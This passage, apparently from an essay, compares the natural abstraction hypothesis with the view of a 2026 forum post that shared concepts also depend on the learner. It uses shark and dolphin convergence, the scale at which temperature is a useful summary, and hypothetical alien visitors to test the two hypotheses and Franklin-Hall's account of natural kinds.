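A related dispute concerns the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed. It holds that short summaries of the world can help predict many distant things, and that many different minds will arrive at the same summaries. Temperature is the standard example. The theorems about natural latents are an attempt to make the idea exact.

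The 2026 forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes agreement between minds from the claim that their shared categories belong to the world. It accepts that minds often converge, but compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors looked very different. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and are shaped very differently. So the shark's shape depends on the water and on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Concepts may likewise depend on the world and on how the learner is built.

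The post's main reason to expect convergence is that thinking takes energy, so every learner benefits from short descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10^25 numbers, but a person trying to catch it needs only a few, such as its position and speed. Almost any learner that deals with things the size of apples should therefore come to think in terms of objects. The author considers this claim weaker than Wentworth's and more likely to be true. Evidence that similar learners agree supports both claims, but it doesn't show that very different learners would agree too.

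Some readers replied that the two hypotheses are not clearly distinct. One argued that the relevant pressures are almost universal, because every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If these pressures are enough to produce the same concepts, then the concepts that similar learners share may be the same ones that come from the structure of the world. The comparison with sharks doesn't settle this, since water resistance, which explains much of their shape, is a fact about the world. The hypotheses do differ in how much agreement they predict would remain if the learner changed. The author's evidence that agreement can be fragile comes from the networks that compared pictures at several resolutions.

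Another reader objected that natural abstractions require one correct similarity space. Three nearly black colours, with faint traces of red, green and blue, are close together if we describe them by the amounts of red, green and blue light they contain. If we describe them by hue, they are as far apart as three colours can be. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory uses information instead of distance. If we record temperatures on an unevenly stretched scale, the distances between them change, but one region's temperature still gives us just as much information about another's. This is a good answer about scales of measurement, but learners must still agree on which parts of the world to compare, as in the case of the four insects.

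### How large is the learner?

Even temperature is a useful summary only at some scales. The speeds of the molecules in a cubic millimetre of air give its temperature almost exactly. But a cube ten nanometres across contains only about 25 molecules, so an estimate based on their speeds would typically be wrong by about 50 degrees. A creature that dealt only with cubes that small would have little use for temperature.

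Timescale also affects which categories a mind forms. A glacier is solid to someone who walks across it, but it would look like a river to a creature that noticed only changes over centuries. That creature might never notice a person. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that human concepts centre on things that measure about a metre, weigh about a kilogram and change over about a second. Human instruments extend this range, but people usually build them to answer questions they already have. Agreement among people could therefore reflect the scale at which we live, even when it also reflects real clusters.

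The categories are still based on facts about the world, not invented. Temperature links large regions of air better than tiny ones, and this is true for creatures of every size. A learner's size affects which of these facts it notices and needs. So two learners of different sizes could both have categories that fit the world and still share very few of them.

### A visitor from another planet

Suppose a visitor arrives who is about our size, has senses like ours and wants to understand its surroundings. Both hypotheses about abstractions predict that it will already think in terms of objects, liquids, containers and tools. If it studies people for long enough, it should also learn about chairs, money and promises. The predictions differ more when we change one thing about the visitor at a time:

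| Change | Natural abstraction hypothesis | *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* | Franklin-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hears echoes and can't see | It still has most of our categories of animals and materials | It shares our broad categories, but more of the finer ones differ | Dogs remain a natural kind if they serve most neighbours |
| It is the size of a bacterium | It finds our categories only if it studies larger things | It shares arithmetic, but probably not cups or dogs | It may be too different from us to count |
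| It cares only about tooth wear | It could work out our species if it explained everything that members of a species share | It groups animals by what wears down their teeth | It has little use for species, which remain natural kinds |

The visitor that uses echoes can recognise dogs without seeing them, as a blind person can, but it will have no concept of red, because colour makes no difference to an echo. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, most of the human concepts it lacks should be missing for the same reason. If concepts depend more on the learner, it may also divide animals and materials in ways we would find strange.

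The visitor interested only in teeth is a harder case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has no reason to build a latent that mediates between the parts, so the theorem about natural latents doesn't apply to it. It could predict tooth wear very well without knowing which animals can breed with each other.

A visitor's moral categories could depend on its way of life. One reader of the post suggested that human societies share ideas of goodness because people are social primates, and that intelligent creatures descended from something like ants might not share them. Another replied that having an instinct is different from having a concept. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, yet they understand both ideas. The ant-like visitor might therefore understand human goodness after watching us, even if it had never needed the idea before.

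If a visitor had no use for the category of species, Franklin-Hall could say it was too different from us to count as a neighbour, so the meeting could not refute her definition. It would still be evidence against her claim that clustered features lead inquirers with very different purposes to the same categories.
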